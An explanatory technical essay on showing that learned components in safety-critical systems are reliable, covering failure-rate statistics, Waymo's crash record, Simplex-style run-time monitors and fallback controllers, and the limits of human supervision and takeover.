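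The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the engineers run the 1,500 overfills over 30 days, 50 a day, and everything that could cause a failure changes only from one day to the next. They have only 30 independent trials, which support a failure probability of about 0.1 instead of 0.002. The 208,884 verification images for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, also amount to far fewer independent trials, because they showed only three human figures, often in images taken a tenth of a second apart. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by letting one failure change the chance of the next. The assessor must then also state how likely this dependence is.

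Finally, the system must stay the same. If engineers repair a fault or retrain a network, they have a new version, and strictly the count starts again at zero. For example, Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with a single software release, when the fleet already had a long record on the road. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that carries over some of the earlier evidence by assuming that the change improved the system, but that assumption was wrong for the school-bus release, on at least one hazard. The paper also cites a proposal to release vehicles in stages, so that a small fleet limits the damage while evidence accumulates.

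### Estimates for each situation

A detector's failure rate usually depends on the conditions, so an overall average can hide a serious weakness. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and counting successes and failures separately for each. If the system assigns an 80% probability to one situation, it adds 0.8 of an observation to that situation's count and divides the remaining 0.2 among the others.

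They tried this on an object detector, using the 10,000 validation images from a public driving data set and counting each person in an image as one trial.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

These rates are for single images, so they don't show how often a car would fail to brake. The average barely reflects performance in fog at dawn or dusk, which accounts for fewer than one in 1,000 observations.

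Herd and colleagues treat this situation mainly as one that needs more data. More data is needed, but if the 22 observations are independent, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 8% to 45%, already well below the rate on a clear day. However, several people can appear in the same image, so the observations may not be independent, and a few difficult images could explain the result.

The small sample also makes the estimate sensitive to the prior. Replacing a pessimistic prior with an optimistic one raised the estimated detection rate in fog from 22% to 28%, but changed the clear-day estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Wrong labels can also distort the estimate. When Herd and colleagues deliberately counted some clear-day results as fog, the detector appeared better in fog than it was.

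This approach needs enough data for every situation. Three conditions with two values each, such as rain or no rain, make eight situations. Showing a failure probability of 0.002 in each would take 12,000 failure-free trials instead of 1,500. Ten such conditions make 1,024 situations, which raises the total to about 1.5 million trials.

### What simulation adds

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so a simulator can save effort by generating only the difficult moments. Suppose a child runs into a car's path once in 100,000 miles, and the safety requirement is at most one collision per 1,000 such encounters. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need 3,000 encounters without a collision to show that the car meets it. That would take about 300 million miles on the road, but a simulator could run the encounters in a few days.

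The result is reliable only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones. If real children sometimes emerge from behind parked vans and simulated children never do, more runs will not reveal the problem. Engineers also cannot validate the simulator just by comparing its collision rate with the real one, because they would need thousands of real encounters, which would again require hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

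Engineers can check parts of a simulator against the real vehicle. They can measure whether the real car needs the same distance as the simulated one to stop on a wet road, and whether its camera loses sight of a dark coat at the same range. They can also compare how often the two cars brake hard, since hard braking is common enough to count. A mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the simulator, but a match on common events would not prove that it is right about rare ones.

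Waymo has used simulation to study deaths, which are too rare for direct comparison. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its system in the place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide useful evidence about mistakes that people make, but they cannot reveal new kinds of crash, such as a car pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it.

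### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the 275 million miles in the first table, and enough to compare several of their crash rates with those of human drivers.

Waymo takes the human rates from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of fault. The crash numbers below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human rate.

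| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and also finds statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96% (interval 87% to 99%).

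Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read every crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. They counted 64 such crashes over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60–75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower (68–89%).

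The size of the benefit depends on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, using the whole urban area, including Oakland, and making no correction for unreported crashes. They also left out Waymo injury crashes that a person would probably not have reported, and still found a reduction of about three quarters. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction across all five areas would fall to about 74%.

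Critics object that the average human driver is too easy a comparison, because it includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Waymo points to insurance data covering 25 million miles, in which its taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, though the comparison still includes impaired drivers.

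Another objection is that many of Waymo's taxis are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had someone inside, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Whether a car is empty affects how severe a crash is, not whether it happens. Waymo notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the similar reduction in airbag crashes is probably the best answer to the objection.

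Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, argues that combined figures can be used as publicity that plays down unusual failures, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The school-bus violations support this concern, because they injured nobody and so appear in no row of the table. The figures also combine many software releases, so they describe Waymo's past service better than the software now on the road.

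Other companies do not publish enough mileage data for a similar comparison. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, and finds that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But this does not show whether any company's cars crash less often. David Harkey, the head of IIHS, says in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

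### Which outcomes the miles can settle

The evidence is strong for injuries and airbag deployments on ordinary streets in these cities, and none of the objections comes close to explaining a difference this large. The overall reduction in serious injuries is also too large to be chance, although it rests on only three Waymo crashes and some cities have too little data to be judged separately. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

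The record does not yet establish the crash risk for some kinds of road user. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's longer record shows 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. Waymo has driven too few miles on motorways to draw conclusions about safety there.

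It is also unclear whether Waymo's vehicles are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human-driven ones. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the death rate in the first table partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.) At that rate, about one vehicle would have been in a fatal crash over Waymo's first 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a reliable comparison.

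The fleet is even further from showing that it meets the strictest engineering targets. At an average of 20 mph, 271 million miles is about 13.6 million hours. Even if the system had never failed dangerously, the 3/p rule would support an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. That limit falls within the SIL 2 band and is about 200 times higher than a target of one failure per billion hours.

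## How monitors and fallback controllers limit the component

When testing cannot show that a learned component is reliable enough, engineers can still design the system to stay safe when the component is wrong. Run-time assurance uses a separate mechanism to check the component's commands during operation and replace any that would lead to a hazard. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, described by Lui Sha in 2001. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the process. A monitor checks how close the process is to its safety limit and switches to a simpler fallback controller while the fallback can still keep the process within that limit. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback thoroughly, but don't have to verify the advanced controller to the same standard.

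F-16 fighters already carry a system of this kind, called Auto GCAS, in which the "advanced controller" is the human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 when a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

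### The switching logic

A monitor that waits for the process to reach its limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still keep the process within its limit, which makes the current state recoverable. In each cycle it does the following:

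1. It reads the state of the process and the command that the advanced controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state at its next check if that command goes through.
3. It works out whether the predicted state is recoverable.
4. If so, it passes the command to the actuator. If not, it sends the fallback's command instead.
5. Once the fallback is in control, it checks whether the process meets the conditions for handing control back.

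If a process starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one, because the monitor allows only commands that lead to another recoverable state. This holds no matter what commands the advanced controller issues, provided that the readings, the prediction and the fallback are correct.

For step 3, engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, which makes the check fast but often too cautious. Or the monitor can simulate the fallback's response in every cycle, as Auto GCAS does with its pull-up. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. The system keeps the last plan that passed the check and follows it if the fallback's next plan fails the check.

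Step 5 needs its own rule because, if the monitor hands control back as soon as the process is recoverable, control may switch back and forth many times a minute and wear out the valve. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper proposes a version that returns control to the neural network and retrains it on the situations that caused the switch.

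Hobbs and colleagues count it as an advantage that engineers can change the advanced controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. That is true of the switching logic, but engineers still have to check the risk budget, because a retrained network may trigger the fallback more often.

### Where the tank's monitor has to switch

In a variation on the solvent tank example, the limit is still 4 metres, but a stronger pump can raise the level 2 centimetres a second, and the valve takes 5 seconds to close. The monitor reads the gauge once a second, and the fallback shuts the valve.

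In the worst case, the level passes the switching point just after a reading. It rises 2 centimetres before the next reading and up to 10 more while the valve closes. The monitor must therefore switch at least 12 centimetres below the limit, at 3.88 metres or lower. The 10-centimetre figure assumes full flow until the valve is completely shut. If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, only half as much liquid would enter in those 5 seconds, but engineers would need measurements to justify a smaller margin.

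The general formula also includes errors in the reading:

margin = fastest rise × (time between readings + delay in the reading + closing time) + largest amount by which the gauge can read low

| What the margin has to cover | Added margin | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| One reading a second and a 5-second valve | 12 cm | 3.88 m |
| A gauge that may read 3 cm too low | 3 cm | 3.85 m |
| Readings that arrive 2 seconds late | 4 cm | 3.81 m |

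The same gauge may also read 3 centimetres too high, so the monitor could act when the liquid is really at 3.78 metres. If the network's target level is 3.80 metres, the monitor will keep interrupting it unnecessarily. The designers then have to lower the target or buy a better gauge.

The lighter solvent from the hazard analysis makes the gauge read 10% low, so when the liquid reaches 3.88 metres the gauge shows only 3.49. A monitor set to switch at a reading of 3.49 metres would be safe with both solvents, but it would leave about 40 centimetres of the tank unused whenever the tank held the usual solvent. That margin is unreasonably large, so a radar gauge is a better solution.

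### Limiting or adjusting the command

The simplest restriction is a fixed limit on the component's output. If a mechanical stop halves the maximum flow into the tank, the level rises at most 1 centimetre a second and the basic margin shrinks from 12 centimetres to 6. But a limit can block a necessary command. Uber's cap on automatic braking, for example, would have weakened the car's response in Tempe.

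A control barrier function makes the limit depend on the state of the process. Let h be the distance between the level and the 4-metre limit. The rule is that h may not shrink faster than some fraction k of itself per second:

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

With k = 0.1, the level may rise at 2 centimetres a second when it stands at 3.80 metres, 1 centimetre a second at 3.90, and not at all at 4.00. If the network's command would open the valve further than the rule allows, a filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the rule. Below 3.80 metres the rule allows more than the pump can deliver, so the filter changes nothing. The valve can keep up because the rule never requires it to close faster than about half its top speed. Engineers would still have to lower the limit to allow for gauge errors and delays.

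*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a demanding test of this method in September 2024, when a filter based on barrier functions flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The paper reports success on all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. Pilots gave the commands, so the flights did not test the filter with a learned controller.

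Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters avoid the abrupt switching of Simplex, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, object that small fluctuations near the limit can still make the commands jump back and forth. They add that on complicated systems the filter may not find an acceptable command in time, and that constructing a valid barrier function for such systems is an open problem.

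### Detecting when the component may be wrong

The tank's monitor measures the hazard directly. Where that is impossible, engineers can look for signs that the learned component is unreliable. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four things to monitor: the component's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the whole system.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of the training images. The National Academies explain that this can fail because a network learns to represent only what its training task required. For example, a network might learn to tell cars from lorries by their rear outline. A car with a ladder sticking out three metres in front might then get almost the same representation as an ordinary car, and the detector would raise no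 alarm.

A related detector checks whether the system is still within its operational design domain. It might use satellite positioning to confirm that a car is on a motorway, and a camera to check for fog. If the fog check uses a neural network, it will make errors too. Engineers can test both kinds of detector only on departures they have thought of or collected. They have to assume that future departures will resemble these, and according to the National Academies, nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

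The component can also report its own uncertainty, which is useful if the reports are calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 99%, it is right 99% of the time. If the component reports high uncertainty about an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down to give the camera time for a better view. Calibration takes fairly little data, but the data have to match the conditions of use closely. A component that is well calibrated overall can still be overconfident in rare conditions such as fog.

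### Missed failures and false alarms

Suppose a component is wrong on 3% of images and a detector catches 90% of these errors. Out of 1,000 images, the component is wrong on 30. The detector catches 27 of these errors and misses 3, so the error rate falls from 3% to 0.3%.

This would be a great improvement for the tank's learned shutoff, which misses 3% of overfills, but the tank would still overflow about once in 500 years, counting failures of the shutoff valve. That is twice as often as its budget allows. The detector would have to catch about 97% of the misses to meet the budget.

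For a component in constant use, the rate of undetected errors can remain far above the target rate for dangerous failures. If 0.3% of images lead to undetected errors, a component that processes ten images a second makes 108 such errors an hour. Meeting a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour would require fewer than one in 100 billion of those errors to be dangerous.

False alarms add to the difficulty because correct outputs are much more common than errors. If the detector also flags 5% of the correct images, it raises about 49 false alarms per 1,000 images alongside its 27 useful ones. The designers can raise the alarm threshold, but then the detector misses more errors.

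Within 80 metres, the check for unfamiliar images in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, removed about 93% of false detections and rejected only about 2% of correct ones. It still discarded nine correct detections for every false one it removed, because false detections were rare.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation before it acts. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models an aircraft guard that aborts only after a set number of failed checks in a row. In a car with a camera that takes ten images a second, waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres in that time, and the designers have to add that distance to the margin.

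The right balance also depends on how people react. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the pilots' timing that an automatic pull-up would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where failing to detect a person matters far more than a false alarm because passengers can usually take the stairs.

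Published rates from real operation are scarce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and auditing for machine-learning software. Many proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic operation. The review covers software services in general, so it provides little direct evidence about vehicles or plants, but published work on physical systems has a similar weakness.

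### The taxiing experiment of 2020

The avionics company Collins Aerospace and its partners built an early neural-network demonstration on Deep Taxi, an experimental Boeing system that used camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft along a runway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network of this type, with about 100 layers and over two million parameters. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

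In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used automated searches in a flight simulator to find conditions that made Boeing's network fail. In some of them, the aircraft left the runway entirely. Retraining the network on these conditions removed several of the failures but could not rule out others.

Cofer and the Collins team added monitors instead. Three of them estimated the distance from the centreline by different means:

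- The preferred monitor used GPS velocity.
- A conventional vision program looked for the painted line. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and could correct the GPS position.
- An inertial monitor calculated the position from measured accelerations if both of the others were unavailable.

Another monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data, which helped the system decide when to resume normal taxiing. The selector used whichever position estimate had the highest confidence. Another program then chose between normal speed, slow and halt, based on the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping point. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, so the aircraft did not have to stop on the runway whenever there was doubt. The team generated the selector and this program from formal specifications, with proofs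 that both were correct.

For the test, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi it at noon. In the runs that Cofer shows, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft before it broke the safety limit. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), by DARPA, the US military research agency that funded the work, also covers related methods from other teams. In a live test on a small aircraft, these methods detected an obscured camera and stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

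These results show that the design can handle failures the team had chosen. Cofer gives no rates of missed failures or unnecessary stops, so the results cannot support a claim about reliability. He also asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. They can on a runway, because GPS and a map locate the aircraft without image recognition.

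*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later system that combines a collision-avoidance network with a conventional backup planner. The system was again tested with a deliberately defective network. Automated taxiing is still in development. In the version Boeing (2025) describes, pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft.

### A robot on a pavement, 2026

Jäger and colleagues built a wheeled robot for parcel delivery and required it to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Two conventional steering controllers served as fallbacks, alone or in combination. In advance, the team calculated the positions and headings from which each fallback could recover, which took about 100 minutes of computing for one controller. On the robot, the monitor's decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control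 cycle.

They first simulated the robot with the equations from their calculation, and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run. Looking one control cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot from straying more than 1 metre in any of the 4,000 runs. They then drove the real robot around circles of three sizes, with similar faults at random moments. The table adds up their results for all fallbacks and circles.

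| How far ahead the monitor looked | Fallback interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one cycle) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. As a result, the real robot often could no longer recover by the time the monitor switched, even though the switching logic was correct for the simulated robot. All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened when the two fallbacks were used together, although each had been safe alone at that setting.

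Looking further ahead solved the problem, but the team found the necessary time, 0.75 seconds, by experiment rather than proof, so the evidence for it is again a count of trials. If the interventions were independent, then by the 3/p rule, 70 without a violation show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4% would fail.

Finally, Jäger and colleagues let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track. The network had been trained to imitate a human driver, and the monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. The fallback intervened once in each of three runs, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path. These figures leave out interventions at the start and end of the track, which the team attributes to breaks in the planned path. Three interventions are far too few to support the team's claim that the framework "guarantees physical safety"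 here.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

A monitor is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the component. In the taxiing system, the network and the conventional vision monitor both depend on a visible centreline. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists obscured markings among the causes that could take a taxiing aircraft off the centreline. If a fifth of the network's errors came from markings hidden from both, the vision monitor could catch at most 80% of the errors.

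A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes both a component and its monitor fail. Two programs that process the same image differently may still both fail when the lens is dirty. GPS is a better check on a camera than a second camera would be, because it does not depend on runway markings or light. A GPS check can also fail, through jamming or an error in the runway map, but these problems seldom coincide with worn markings unless they share a cause.

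A protective mechanism can also cause an accident if it acts on a bad sensor reading, as MCAS did. The designers of Auto GCAS considered that, if the navigation system failed, the aircraft might roll upside down and "pull up" into the ground. They added checks on the sensors and computers, and Auto GCAS does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This prevents a harmful intervention but leaves the pilot without Auto GCAS's protection until the fault clears.

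### Hazards that no simple monitor can measure

No simple gauge can warn a car of a pedestrian it has not detected, but engineers can sometimes monitor a cruder condition, such as whether something solid is within the car's stopping distance. Lidar can detect this without identifying the object, and the car can brake for anything large enough. This would catch many pedestrians whom a network had misclassified, but the car would also sometimes brake for steam or blowing rubbish.

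Monitors need a different rule for people hidden behind an obstacle. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It can stop in time only if its speed is about 32 km/h or less. A monitor cannot detect the hidden person, but it can measure the clear distance and limit the speed accordingly. The rule protects only people who step out at least 10 metres ahead, and a car that allowed for someone stepping out at any moment would hardly move in a city. Engineers therefore have to state which behaviour they assume and accept some risk that people will act differently.

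### Systems that cannot simply stop

The tank's fallback is easy to verify because it only has to shut a valve. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback that keeps it flying. Hobbs and colleagues describe circling in a clear area as a safe pattern for aircraft that cannot hover, and a safe orbit as the equivalent for spacecraft. The monitor has to check that the aircraft can always reach such a circle without hitting anything. The aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out, so a complete fallback also needs a way to land.

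A power grid is harder still, because supply has to match demand from second to second and switching everything off would cut power to hospitals and water pumps. If a learned controller sets the output of power stations, its fallback must be a conventional controller that can keep the grid balanced for as long as the fault lasts, perhaps at higher cost. The fallback may have to disconnect some customers to protect the rest, which can endanger the people who lose power even though it keeps the equipment safe.

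The fallback also has to cope with the state the system is in at handover. A conventional controller might run a grid well under normal conditions but fail if the learned controller has already overloaded several lines. The monitor must switch to the fallback before that point, and calculating where that point lies requires a model of the whole network and its protective equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller doesn't need to do everything the advanced one can. But on a grid or an aircraft it still has to do a great deal, which makes it harder to verify. Designers often leave the most difficult cases to a human operator, who then has to take over when the system is hardest to control.

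## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

People supervise automated systems in three main ways. They approve each action before it happens, watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or take over when the system prompts them to.

| Role | What the person must see | What they must understand | What they must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | The proposed action and the state of the process | Whether the action is safe now | Accept or refuse | As long as the process can wait |
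| Watching | Signs of trouble, without a prompt | What the system should be doing | Notice and override | From the first visible sign until it is too late to act |
| Taking over | The alert and the surroundings | What is happening and what to do | Control the process by hand | From the alert until it is too late to act |

Approval works only if the operator has time to think about each decision. If the solvent tank's network adjusted the valve once a second, an operator would have to approve 3,600 commands an hour. If it proposed a new target level once an hour, the operator could check each proposal against the gauge and the delivery schedule. But if one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator on eight-hour shifts will see one only about once every 125 shifts, and by then may be approving proposals out of habit.

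### Taking over a car at speed

Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h detects a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop, which leaves the driver 133 metres, or 4.4 seconds, to respond.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to take over. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used 519 averages from that collection, one for each experimental condition. The table also includes individual times from Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 study of non-urgent takeovers, as reported in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026).

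| Measurement | Takeover time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest average for any condition | 0.69 s | 21 m |
| Longest average for any condition | 19.79 s | 605 m |
| Fastest driver, no urgency | 1.9 s | 58 m |
| Slowest driver, no urgency | 25.7 s | 785 m |

Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, so some of the long times probably came from drivers who saw no need to hurry. They also responded faster when they had no phone or other device in their hands, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Experiments with repeated takeovers may therefore make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road, where a request might come once in several months. Response times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer.

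Alerts seem to help drivers take over faster. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates them with takeover times about 65% shorter.

These numbers are still a poor basis for a safety claim. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that an average hides the drivers who took much longer, and that the collisions are among those slow cases. The participants also knew they were in an experiment. In addition, the measurement usually ends too early. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) counts takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds has a takeover time of two seconds, even if they haven't yet noticed the lorry in the next lane.

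A car that has only 4.4 seconds to spare therefore has to start braking by itself, whether or not the driver responds.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including abnormal situations, which are often the most difficult. The operator also gets less practice, because the machine handles the ordinary work that used to teach people how the process behaves.

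Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and has to take over when something is already wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills.

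An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no such preparation.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, wrote that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. The limit surely varies with the job, but the Uber operator in Tempe, who spent about a third of the drive looking down, is a recent example of the same difficulty. Making people write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

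Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose liquid leaks into the tank through the drain line, a little faster each day. The network closes the inflow valve slightly further to compensate, so the level stays on target and the operator sees nothing unusual. Once the valve is fully shut, the network can no longer offset the leak, and the level starts to rise.

The paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do.

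Learned components probably make Bainbridge's problem worse. "Ironies of Automation" advised that, if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow. People can't follow a deep network's methods or keep up with its pace. Bainbridge also recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Practice can maintain general skills, but it can't include simulations of faults that nobody has anticipated.

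### Where people do well

People supervise much better when they have time. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, and said the plant should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences are unacceptable.

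*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) cites estimates from nuclear control rooms that put the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90% after 10 minutes and 99% after 40. It also reports drills at three chemical companies, in which a supervisor handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. All 98 drills in the published sample succeeded. The average response time for each type of alarm was roughly two to seven minutes, and the time limits were 10 to 30 minutes.

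If the drills were independent and realistic, 98 successes would support a failure rate below about 3%. However, the card told operators there was an alarm, so the drills did not test whether they would notice one. Each type of alarm also had only 5 to 12 drills, and it takes about 29 without a failure to show that the failure rate for a single type is below 10%. Bridges and colleagues are consultants in this field, so they have some interest in the method, but the drills are still better evidence than an untested procedure.

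An operator can also recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown, which a fixed shutoff cannot do. Bridges and colleagues value this ability. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though procedures and automation would seldom work if people didn't adapt to circumstances.

Human supervision depends on the operator having good information. In 2005 a fuel tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. According to a Joint Research Centre diagram of the accident, the tank's gauge had stuck, so the control-room display showed a flat line. The level alarms used the same gauge and never sounded, and a separate high-level switch was in the wrong position. Staff already distrusted the gauges and, according to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, used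 an alarm clock to estimate when a tank would be nearly full. This was a sensible improvisation, but it could not replace a working measurement, and watching the display more carefully would not have helped.

Too many alarms can be as bad as none. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. IChemE guidance gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. A learned monitor that often raises false alarms could easily cause a flood.

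### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars and trucks can send a request for help to a person elsewhere. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the industry's definition of remote assistance as information or advice for a vehicle in a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle keeps control of its steering and brakes.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance for self-driving vehicles. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo replied that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. They answer questions from the cars, on average within seconds, but don't watch them, and Waymo does not rely on the assistants to avoid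 collisions.

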